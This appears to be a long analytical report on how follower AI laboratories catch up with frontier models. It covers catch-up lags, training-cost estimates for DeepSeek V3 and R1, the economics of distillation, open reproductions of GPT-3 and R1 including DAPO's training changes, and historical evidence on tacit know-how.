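| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 1 trillion | SemiAnalysis' agent tests | weights, method of the original K2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 2.8 trillion | Epoch AI's index | weights, outline of the design |

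Rivals took much longer to match GPT-4 than to catch up in the other cases. One plausible reason is that they had to pre-train far larger models than they had built before, whereas after o1 they could apply RL to models they already had. This would also explain how Alibaba got a 32-billion-parameter model past o1-preview in mathematics within three months. But firms also had more money and chips by late 2024 than in 2023, and the four cases can't separate these causes.

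A follower with a short lag may also have done some of the work before the leader's launch. DeepSeek had its scoring method before o1, and Moonshot was training agents before Opus 4.5. Mansfield found the same in older industries, where an imitator could begin research before the innovator's product was on sale.

The comparison's biggest weakness is that every follower in the table succeeded. Timing only the first to catch up underestimates how long a typical follower needs. Lambert and Brand discuss seven or eight Chinese laboratories that build large models, but only DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in the table. Lambert says Alibaba's largest models have usually been less impressive than its small ones.

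A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose eight laboratories set out to match a new model, and each is equally likely to take any length of time from 4 to 20 months, independently of the others. The average laboratory takes 12 months, while the fastest takes 4 + 16/9 months on average, or a little under six. A case history of only the fastest laboratory would report a lag of about six months, even though about half of the laboratories needed at least twice as long.

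The time a successful follower took to catch up may be the right measure for a leader worried about losing customers, because one good rival is enough to draw them away. But it is far too optimistic for an investor deciding whether to fund a particular follower. Inflection had money, well-known founders and a model close to GPT-4, but it lost most of its staff to Microsoft within two weeks of announcing that model.

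## Estimates of what catching up costs

The best-known estimate of what it costs to catch up is $5.6 million. DeepSeek published this figure in December 2024 for V3, the model from which it later built R1. The figure covers only the computing time for the final training run. A firm that wants to match a frontier model also has to pay for experiments, data, staff and the hardware that serves its customers.

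### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek multiplied GPU-hours by a rental price, a GPU-hour being one hour's use of one AI chip. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. They needed 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, for each trillion tokens. The 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training therefore took 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek added two smaller stages and assumed a price of $2 an hour:

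| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The computing time DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible, though some people suspected the company of hiding some. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI calculated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's chips would have needed to run at only 23% of their theoretical speed to do this in the reported time.

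The dollar figure is less certain than the GPU-hour count because it depends on the assumed price of computing. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts that a model like DeepSeek's V3 would take 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's count, but cost only $2.9 million, because the paper assumes cheaper computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's count would come to $8.4 million.

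### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek said the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes wages and the servers that answer customers' requests. Part of V3's post-training data came from an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 GPU hours listed for post-training don't include the hours used to train that model.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total, plus $944 million to operate them. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, so V3's final run would have used about 4% of them. The $1.6 billion can't all be attributed to V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, a hedge fund that used them for trading, and the same servers can train many models.

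Staff alone probably cost more than the final run. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees. If each earned $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which is Epoch AI's range for junior researchers at DeepSeek, the annual payroll would be $15 million to $30 million.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because of a different omission, the true cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly took from American models. Every Claude model on the agencies' list for DeepSeek came out after V3 and can only have helped later versions. But the list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out early enough that they could have helped V3.

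The cost of experiments is easier to estimate for companies that publish accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Zhipu. It estimates how many operations each released model took to train, converts these to dollars using a range of chip prices and speeds, and divides the result by the firm's spending on research computing. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

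If V3's final run was a similar share of DeepSeek's research computing, all the computing used to develop it cost between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only illustrative because DeepSeek has not published its accounts, but it is a better starting point than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion.

Denain and Wu also tested whether followers can skip some of these experiments. If they can, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded, though this is an underestimate because the research spending still includes video. The idea remains unproven because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

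### The whole bill at three companies

Epoch AI has also divided up the total spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu. The figures are in millions of dollars and cover different periods:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
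| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Anthropic's numbers come from press reports of its projections, so they are less reliable than those in the two Chinese companies' filings. Research computing is the largest item at all three. The table has no separate row for data. Companies generate some data with their own models, which counts as research computing, and buy some from outside. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax outsources its data labelling and has no training clusters of its own.

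Serving customers took 28% of Anthropic's spending but only 3% of Zhipu's. A follower can therefore match a model for much less than the leader's total spending, but it will need far more hardware if it also wins the leader's customers. A developer of open-weight models can avoid some of that expense by letting other companies host the models.

### R1 and o1

DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000. It used the same method, counting 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. The experimental R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself 41,000, and making the fine-tuning data 5,000. This comes on top of about $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out, and it excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

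Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that this stage cost about $1 million, more than three times the actual figure. DeepSeek hadn't said how many attempts the model made at each question, so Epoch AI assumed 64, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, but the real number was 16.

Estimates for closed models are based on much less information. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, including its base model, and that training o1 took 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure is speculative and based on the assumption that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little additional computing power. At R1's cost per operation, o1 would have cost roughly $60 million to train.

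Most of the tenfold difference therefore comes from the two base models, V3 and GPT-4o, rather than from the two ways of teaching a model to reason. For a firm that already had V3, the final runs needed to match o1 on many tests added only about 5% to the training cost. A firm without a strong base model would have had to build or download one first.

### Can a follower make up a tenfold gap?

According to the table above, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, assuming both Chinese firms kept spending at the same rate all year. It spent about 28 times as much as MiniMax alone and 18 times as much as Zhipu alone. On research computing only, it spent about seven times as much as the two together.

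A follower can try to use its chips more efficiently. Epoch AI measures such improvements in terms of effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. Suppose a leader has ten units of computing and a follower has one. If both adopt a method that triples efficiency, the leader has 30 effective units and the follower has three, so the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower can use the method, it has three units against the leader's ten. To match the leader, it would need a tenfold improvement that the leader couldn't use.

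By this test, Epoch AI finds that neither original research nor borrowed ideas help followers much more than leaders, who also benefit from both. One study of other industries found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with computing power, but it gives little support for a tenfold benefit.

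Distillation is better at narrowing the gap between followers and the leader because a follower has a stronger model to learn from and the leader usually doesn't. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold. That would probably still leave followers short of the frontier, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this.

This conclusion is about matching the leader's current model. R1 came close to o1 with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, but OpenAI had already announced o3. A follower may match each of the leader's models after a delay but never have enough computing power to take the lead. The conclusion also depends on companies using their chips about equally well, but Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. A leader can also run more copies of its best models to speed up its own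 research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the ratio between the two companies' spending stayed the same.

### The price of copied data

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI rounds this down to 10 million and assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 100 billion tokens.

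The American agencies accuse MiniMax of distilling Claude Sonnet 4, among other models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Sonnet 4 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If all 100 billion tokens were output, they would cost $1.5 million. If 80% were input, as might happen when a coding agent rereads long files, they would cost $540,000.

The higher sum is about a quarter of the cost of V3's final run, and about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in nine months. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even 400 billion tokens, all of them output from Claude Opus 4.5 at $25 per million, would cost $10 million, which is modest by the industry's standards. The American agencies accuse Chinese companies of buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing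 them, so the firms may have paid less than list price.

A useful data set can also be much smaller. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. That many output tokens from Sonnet 4 would cost $60,000.

Interconnects points out that a stronger model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, so developers who buy them still have to experiment to find out which ones help. In reinforcement learning, the student must also learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing. Copied data may appeal to Chinese laboratories mainly because it requires few chips. A firm with more money than it can spend on scarce hardware can effectively rent the leader's computing power by buying answers from its model.

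### The falling cost of a given capability

A follower would save money by arriving later even if it copied nothing from the leader, because chips get cheaper and developers everywhere find better methods. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Some of that decline comes from competition and cheaper hardware, and better algorithms account for a factor of about three a year.

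Estimates for training are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. It also cites a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a factor of about four a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much higher rate. For each score on Artificial Analysis' index, it tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach that score to date. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year at the median, and about 60-fold by a weighted average. These rates describe followers more directly, because they measure how much less compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. They therefore include any reductions from distillation or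 from training for the test, so they can't be used to separate copying from general progress.

The explanation for R1 depends on the assumed rate of progress. GPT-4o came out seven and a half months before V3. At threefold a year, ordinary progress over that time would halve the computing needed, leaving a fivefold difference between o1 and R1 to explain. DeepSeek's own ingenuity, copied data or a mistaken guess about o1 could each account for part of that difference. At 16-fold a year, less than a twofold difference would remain, and at 60-fold, ordinary progress would account for all of it.

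DeepSeek's V3 can be compared with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B without guessing about a closed model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3 five months later, and that V3 did at least as well despite DeepSeek's weaker chips. Nearly all of the difference in hours comes from V3's design, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

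The cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's trends, updated in November 2026. Suppose a leader spent $100 million on a training run a year ago. If better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given capability by two-thirds each year, a follower could match that model today for about $33 million, while the leader would be spending $350 million on its next one. A follower only four months behind would spend about $69 million, or 69% of the leader's cost, which is close to the 65% that Mansfield found for imitators in older industries.

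### Spending in late 2026

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is close to $40 billion a year, and the rate has been growing fourfold annually. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

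The followers have much less income to pay for such growth. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Some, such as Alibaba, can draw on other businesses, but MiniMax and Zhipu depend mainly on investors. Just to keep Anthropic's proportional lead in computing at its 2025 level, these two firms would together have to spend about $3.7 billion a year, roughly six times their 2025 rate.

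## Open reproductions of frontier results

When a lab announces a result but withholds part of the method, outside researchers often try to reproduce it publicly. Unlike most commercial followers, they usually explain what slowed them down. The result they were trying to match and the date it appeared are also public, so their attempts give some idea of how much the withheld details matter.

### Rebuilding GPT-3

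OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020. The paper gave the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an API. Several open models followed:

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 10 | 2.7 billion | far weaker |
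| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 12 | 6 billion | about level with OpenAI's own 6.7-billion version |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 | 20 billion | weaker |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | about 2% less accurate |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 25 | 176 billion | similar, but not a copy |

EleutherAI, a research collective started by volunteers, wanted to match GPT-3, but its largest model had about a ninth as many parameters. Meta matched GPT-3's size, though only researchers it approved could download the full model. BigScience, an international collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and let anyone download it.

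Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how GPT-3's capabilities spread. It covers GPT-3 and eight similar models, and Cottier also consulted about 30 experts by interview or email. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model indisputably better than GPT-3, which was then almost 30 months old.

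Google's DeepMind, a rich rival, had needed much less time. It finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published. It published the result a year later, though Cottier estimates that it could have done so nine months sooner. The publication dates alone would suggest that DeepMind was 18 months behind.

The main obstacle for everyone else was a lack of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models before. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million. With experiments and failed attempts included, the computing bills were $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11.

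Meta paid about an eighth as much for computing as OpenAI, whereas Mansfield found that imitators in older industries spent 65% as much as innovators. Most of Meta's saving probably came from waiting, since its chips were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used two years earlier. By comparison, Cottier thinks that knowing all of a model's training settings saves only about 8% of the computing cost of replicating it (range 1% to 20%).

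Meta's experiments cost about two and a half times as much as its final run, compared with three times for OpenAI. If those estimates are right, the published recipe saved Meta surprisingly little trial and error. But the estimates are very uncertain, and OpenAI's total could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million.

Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier thought only three to seven laboratories in the world had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a budget of $2 million. A team with $10 million could pay for more failures and slower training, so it would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

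The lack of ready-made training code delayed the 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, a small group, by about two months, but delayed the project of Meta's larger team by only two weeks. EleutherAI lost about another month because it lacked a large enough data set, and saved a month by reusing GPT-3's published settings. Cottier warns that many of these figures are rough guesses based on a few cases of one kind of model. The ranking of the obstacles is probably more reliable than the number of weeks.

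### Rebuilding R1

Outsiders trying to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had the weights and a description of the method, but not the training data or the code.

The first results came within two weeks. For TinyZero, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on the numbers puzzle from the game show *Countdown*, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, anyone could spend less than $30 to reproduce the moment when the model begins to revise its approach. Press coverage made broader claims, as in The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental version, in that one game. The $30 also excluded the cost of training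 the base model, which someone else had already done.

DeepScaleR went further in mathematics. Luo, Tan and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's RL procedure on it would take at least 70,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. They cut this to 3,800 hours, or $4,500, by limiting the length of the model's answers at first, then raising the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens. At the same hourly price, 70,000 hours would have cost about $83,000.

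The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Luo and colleagues say this beats o1-preview, which they list at 40.0%, but OpenAI reported 44.6% for o1-preview. The result was cheap partly because DeepSeek had paid for the earlier stages, and the comparison doesn't cover o1-preview's abilities outside mathematics.

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 in three steps: match DeepSeek's small distilled models by training on R1's answers, rebuild R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and take a base model through the whole training process. R1's answers averaged 6,000 tokens, and two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each could handle only eight requests at a time, so the team moved to four servers to collect them.

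Hugging Face's team finished step one on 26 May 2025, four months after R1's release. *Open R1* reports that the team's 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% on the AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent. The team also released the 350,000 reasoning traces it used. A year later, the project page still didn't list the other two steps as complete. They may not have been too hard, because DeepSeek had released a better R1 two days after the team finished step one, leaving less and less reason to reproduce the old one.

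Two company-backed teams matched one of DeepSeek's RL results. Besides training its own large model, DeepSeek had applied the R1-Zero method to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47% on the AIME. Other teams could target this result because the base model was available to anyone. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese startup StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached 48.1% and slightly beat DeepSeek's results on two other tests. Another team, led by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua, had already reached 50% in mid-March. Neither team published its costs.

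Hu and colleagues had to work out the training settings for themselves. They used an older algorithm than DeepSeek's, called PPO, which trains a second network to predict the final score as the model writes its answer. A token's advantage then depends on how the prediction changes afterwards and on the score the answer finally gets. A setting called λ controls how much weight later events receive. At 0.95, a value they tested, the final score has only 0.6% of its full weight for a token written 100 tokens earlier. Training was slow and unstable at that value but steady at 1, where the advantage is simply

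*A* = final score − predicted score

Specialists usually consider that setting a poor choice, but it probably works here because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on its answer.

The quantity of data mattered too. Progress soon stalled when the team trained on 7,500 problems from a standard mathematics collection, so it assembled about 129,000. It then finished training on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. The team also dropped the penalty DeepSeek used to keep the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, and found that training went better without it. The ByteDance team dropped the same penalty.

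### Worked example: DAPO

The ByteDance team began with plain GRPO, DeepSeek's group-scoring method. On the same base model, it scored 30% instead of DeepSeek's 47%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and noted that other groups had run into similar trouble. They then made five changes, one on top of another:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score (%) |
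|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens become likely faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 |

The length limit caused trouble because the program had been penalising every answer that hit it, even when the reasoning was sound. Ignoring those answers removed a misleading signal. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, and the team later added a gentler penalty for length. It starts above 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480.

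The second change dealt with answers that were becoming nearly identical. In each round of training, GRPO usually keeps a token's probability within 20% above or below its previous value. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while the upper limit has no effect on a token at 90%, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. The model can therefore settle on familiar choices before it has tried the alternatives. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. If a token rose by the maximum every time, it would take 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

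GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learns less than it should from good long answers and is barely penalized for long stretches of gibberish. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

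The last change gave the largest gain. Under group scoring, the model learns nothing from a question if its attempts are all right or all wrong, and it gets all of them right more often as it improves. If it solves a question 95% of the time, it will get all 16 attempts right 44% of the time. The team discarded questions with all-right or all-wrong attempts and drew new ones until it had a full batch. This meant generating more answers, but training took fewer steps, so the total time hardly changed.

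The gain attributed to each change depends on the order in which the team made them. Replacing questions might have added less than eight points if the team had done it first. The final three-point lead over DeepSeek is also less significant than it seems, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Hugging Face measured 63.0% on the exam for one of DeepSeek's published models, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0%. The three-point lead is well within that seven-point gap, but the original 17-point shortfall is harder to explain by differences in testing.

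The efficiency claims are based on training steps, which are a poor measure of computing power because the work done in each step varies between teams. Yu and colleagues at ByteDance report using half as many steps as DeepSeek, and Hu and colleagues at StepFun report using a tenth as many. Both teams generated 8,192 answers at a time, but the ByteDance team updated its model 16 times per batch, while the StepFun team updated its model only once.

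DeepSeek may not have used any of these five changes. The StepFun team reached nearly the same score with a different algorithm, so more than one method works. Because DeepSeek left out details, two capable teams spent about two months searching for a method that worked, and they published their code and data so that others wouldn't have to repeat the search.

### Fully open models in 2026

A Hugging Face report from autumn 2026 puts open models two to five months behind the frontier, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. That estimate covers models people can download and use, but most open-weight models still come without the training data needed to rebuild them.

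Ai2, an American non-profit institute, is one of the few developers to release fully open models. These releases include the training data and code as well as the weights, according to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). Its Olmo 3, from November 2025, was the first fully open reasoning model with at least 32 billion parameters, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, whose author helped to build the model.

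Ai2's latest releases are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released on 30 November. The largest has about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Ai2 saved copies throughout training so that researchers can watch abilities develop or restart training from any point with a different recipe. The Olmicro models are tools for studying how models work, and are useful even if they don't match Claude or GPT-6. Ai2 also announced web and research agents and a multimodal model for the same week, but made no comparison with frontier models.

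Ai2's funding limits its choices. Its *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open AI infrastructure. The infrastructure began operating in May. The entire award is less than 4% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025.

### What outsiders' results say about richer rivals

An open project can demonstrate a new training method quickly if it can download a good base model. TinyZero did so in less than two weeks, whereas the first small imitation of GPT-3 took ten months because EleutherAI had to pre-train it. Matching GPT-3's full performance took 23 months, and none of these five projects trained a model of R1's size to R1's standard.

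Those delays are a poor guide to how long a well-funded competitor would need. DeepMind overtook GPT-3 sixteen months before Meta matched it. Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and had lacked only the insight that such models were so useful. Small details that delay an independent group for months may delay a large laboratory for a few weeks.

Companies may also solve a problem before anyone publicly explains how. The ByteDance team published a method for getting a 32-billion-parameter model to 50% on the AIME, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview had reached that score nearly four months earlier.

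In other ways, these projects had an easier job than a commercial follower. They could download R1, ask it for as many answers as they liked and read its reasoning in full. Rivals trying to match o1 had no weights to test and only a few published examples of its reasoning. The reproductions also concentrated on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences during training, and that even careful predictions often fail. They could test their ideas on a 32-billion-parameter model, but repeating those tests on a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost far more, and few companies have the chips to do it.

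## Evidence on tacit know-how and demonstration effects

ByteDance's researchers could not at first reproduce DeepSeek's RL results from the published method. Authors may leave out part of what they know because they want to keep it from rivals, don't think it matters, or can't put it into words.

People can write down codified knowledge, such as a formula or a program, and send it to a stranger. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If training a frontier model depends heavily on tacit knowledge, followers must hire people who have done it before or learn slowly by trial and error. Through the demonstration effect, a rival's success can speed followers up even if they learn nothing about how the rival did it.

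### Lasers and atomic bombs

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing scientists at seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at normal air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had operated one in early 1968 and announced it two years later. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned from each other through visits, phone calls and transfers of staff. Of the 12 links through which they passed on the knowledge, four involved people moving for a long period.

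Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something, but never enough for others to repeat it. But often the builders didn't know which details mattered. Collins describes one such detail in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

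Builders could also worry about details that didn't matter. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curve it had been given, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case.

For a 1995 study of nuclear weapons, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several national programmes. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team's attempt to copy it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain took five years, although some of its scientists had worked on the original and wrote a manual from memory.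 The British team never found a way to stop its explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so it filled the gaps with PVC tape.

These times are weak evidence about know-how, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie acknowledges this and declines to estimate how long the design work alone would take. Britain had people with direct experience and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none but gave the project top priority. Every later national programme's first test also seems to have worked, which weakens any strong claim that a bomb can't be built without the original designers' skills. Three of the four other countries that went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States, so tacit knowledge may matter most for a newcomer's first success.

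Tacit knowledge exists only in people, so it can disappear. Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers, and that the number was falling fast.

### Meta's training logbook

Few AI developers have documented their difficulties as thoroughly as Meta did with OPT-175B, its attempt to match GPT-3. The team largely followed GPT-3's published settings and released a 114-page logbook of what went wrong. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and that the team replaced more than 100 machines. According to the notes in *OPT-175B*, training was running for only an estimated 52% to 59% of those two months.

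Training sometimes became unstable. When the model's prediction error shot up, the team went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The team learned to choose a copy from which the signals in the network's last layer would settle down rather than keep growing. It also tried a different training algorithm, but progress stalled and it switched back.

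*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based on the logbook, adds that a bug in the code spoiled some early runs and that settings that suited small models did not always suit the large one. Engineers had little time for experiments because idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

Meta's engineers could not have learned how to handle these problems from GPT-3's published settings. But the logbook shows that people can write down much of this know-how. In *OPT-175B large language model applications*, Meta AI says it hopes the logbook will help newcomers to the field. Such complete logbooks are rare, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a later group of open models. Teachers have since turned some of the same lessons into courses. In *Pretraining LLMs*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) set aside about an hour for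 crashes, saved copies and automatic restarts, for an audience that knew supercomputers but might never have trained a large language model.

OPT may also have been unusually difficult to train. BigScience's similarly large model had only one sudden rise in error during training and recovered quickly, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports that it needed less human intervention than comparable projects. BigScience released its model two months after Meta released OPT, so the logbook can't explain much of the difference.

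Engineers can also build know-how into software or equipment that others can use without fully understanding it. MacKenzie warns against assuming that this removes the need for skill. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear programme, but a shortage of skilled people held the programme back, and it had not produced a bomb by 1991. Similarly, an AI laboratory can download good training code and still not know what to do when a run fails.

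### Salaries, Llama 4 and newcomers

High pay for researchers doesn't by itself show that their know-how is scarce. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, but junior staff have had the least time to learn unwritten skills, so these salaries probably reflect general ability and the competition for it. Pay for experienced researchers is more relevant. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories pay exorbitant amounts for the best people and often poach them from one another, but that pay could reflect their talent as well as their knowledge.

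Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known example of a disappointing model from a well-funded follower. Meta also had plenty of chips and had already trained OPT and Llama 3.1-405B. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs* that Llama 4 "imploded" because of internal politics. He said vice-presidents competed for influence and tried to show that their own contributions had raised benchmark scores.

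Lambert was not on the team, but he says many people tell the same story. If he is right, Meta's failure shows that a laboratory needs more than its researchers' knowledge. Someone also has to decide which of their ideas go into the model, and doing that well may itself be a skill that is hard to write down. The failure would be weak evidence on whether Meta's researchers lacked some skill that rivals had.

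Some newcomers have done much better than a strong theory of tacit knowledge would predict. Xiaomi is known for phones, but by April 2026 its model was level with Moonshot's on Artificial Analysis' index. Lambert visited both companies that spring and was surprised by how good Xiaomi's new team was. He also found students doing important work at several Chinese laboratories. He thinks the students have fewer fixed habits and more time to absorb the details of a complicated system.

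However, a company new to the field can have experienced staff. Xiaomi employs Luo Fuli, whom Lambert considers the closest thing Chinese AI has to a star researcher. Whether Xiaomi's success is evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge depends on where the rest of the team learned to train models.

Detailed technical reports have made it easier to join the field, but the methods they describe don't always work as well elsewhere. Other Chinese laboratories have tested DeepSeek's published ideas and found that some don't improve their own models. Lambert attributes this to developers designing each model around their own chips, training data and plans for serving it. Like the laser builders, DeepSeek may not know which parts of its method depend on its own circumstances.

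### The value of knowing that something works

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that a new training method can work at all. If it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. An attempt costs $100 million, and success would be worth $500 million. (These figures are invented.) The first attempt then has a 15% chance of success and is worth $75 million on average, less than it costs, so the laboratory spends its money on something else.

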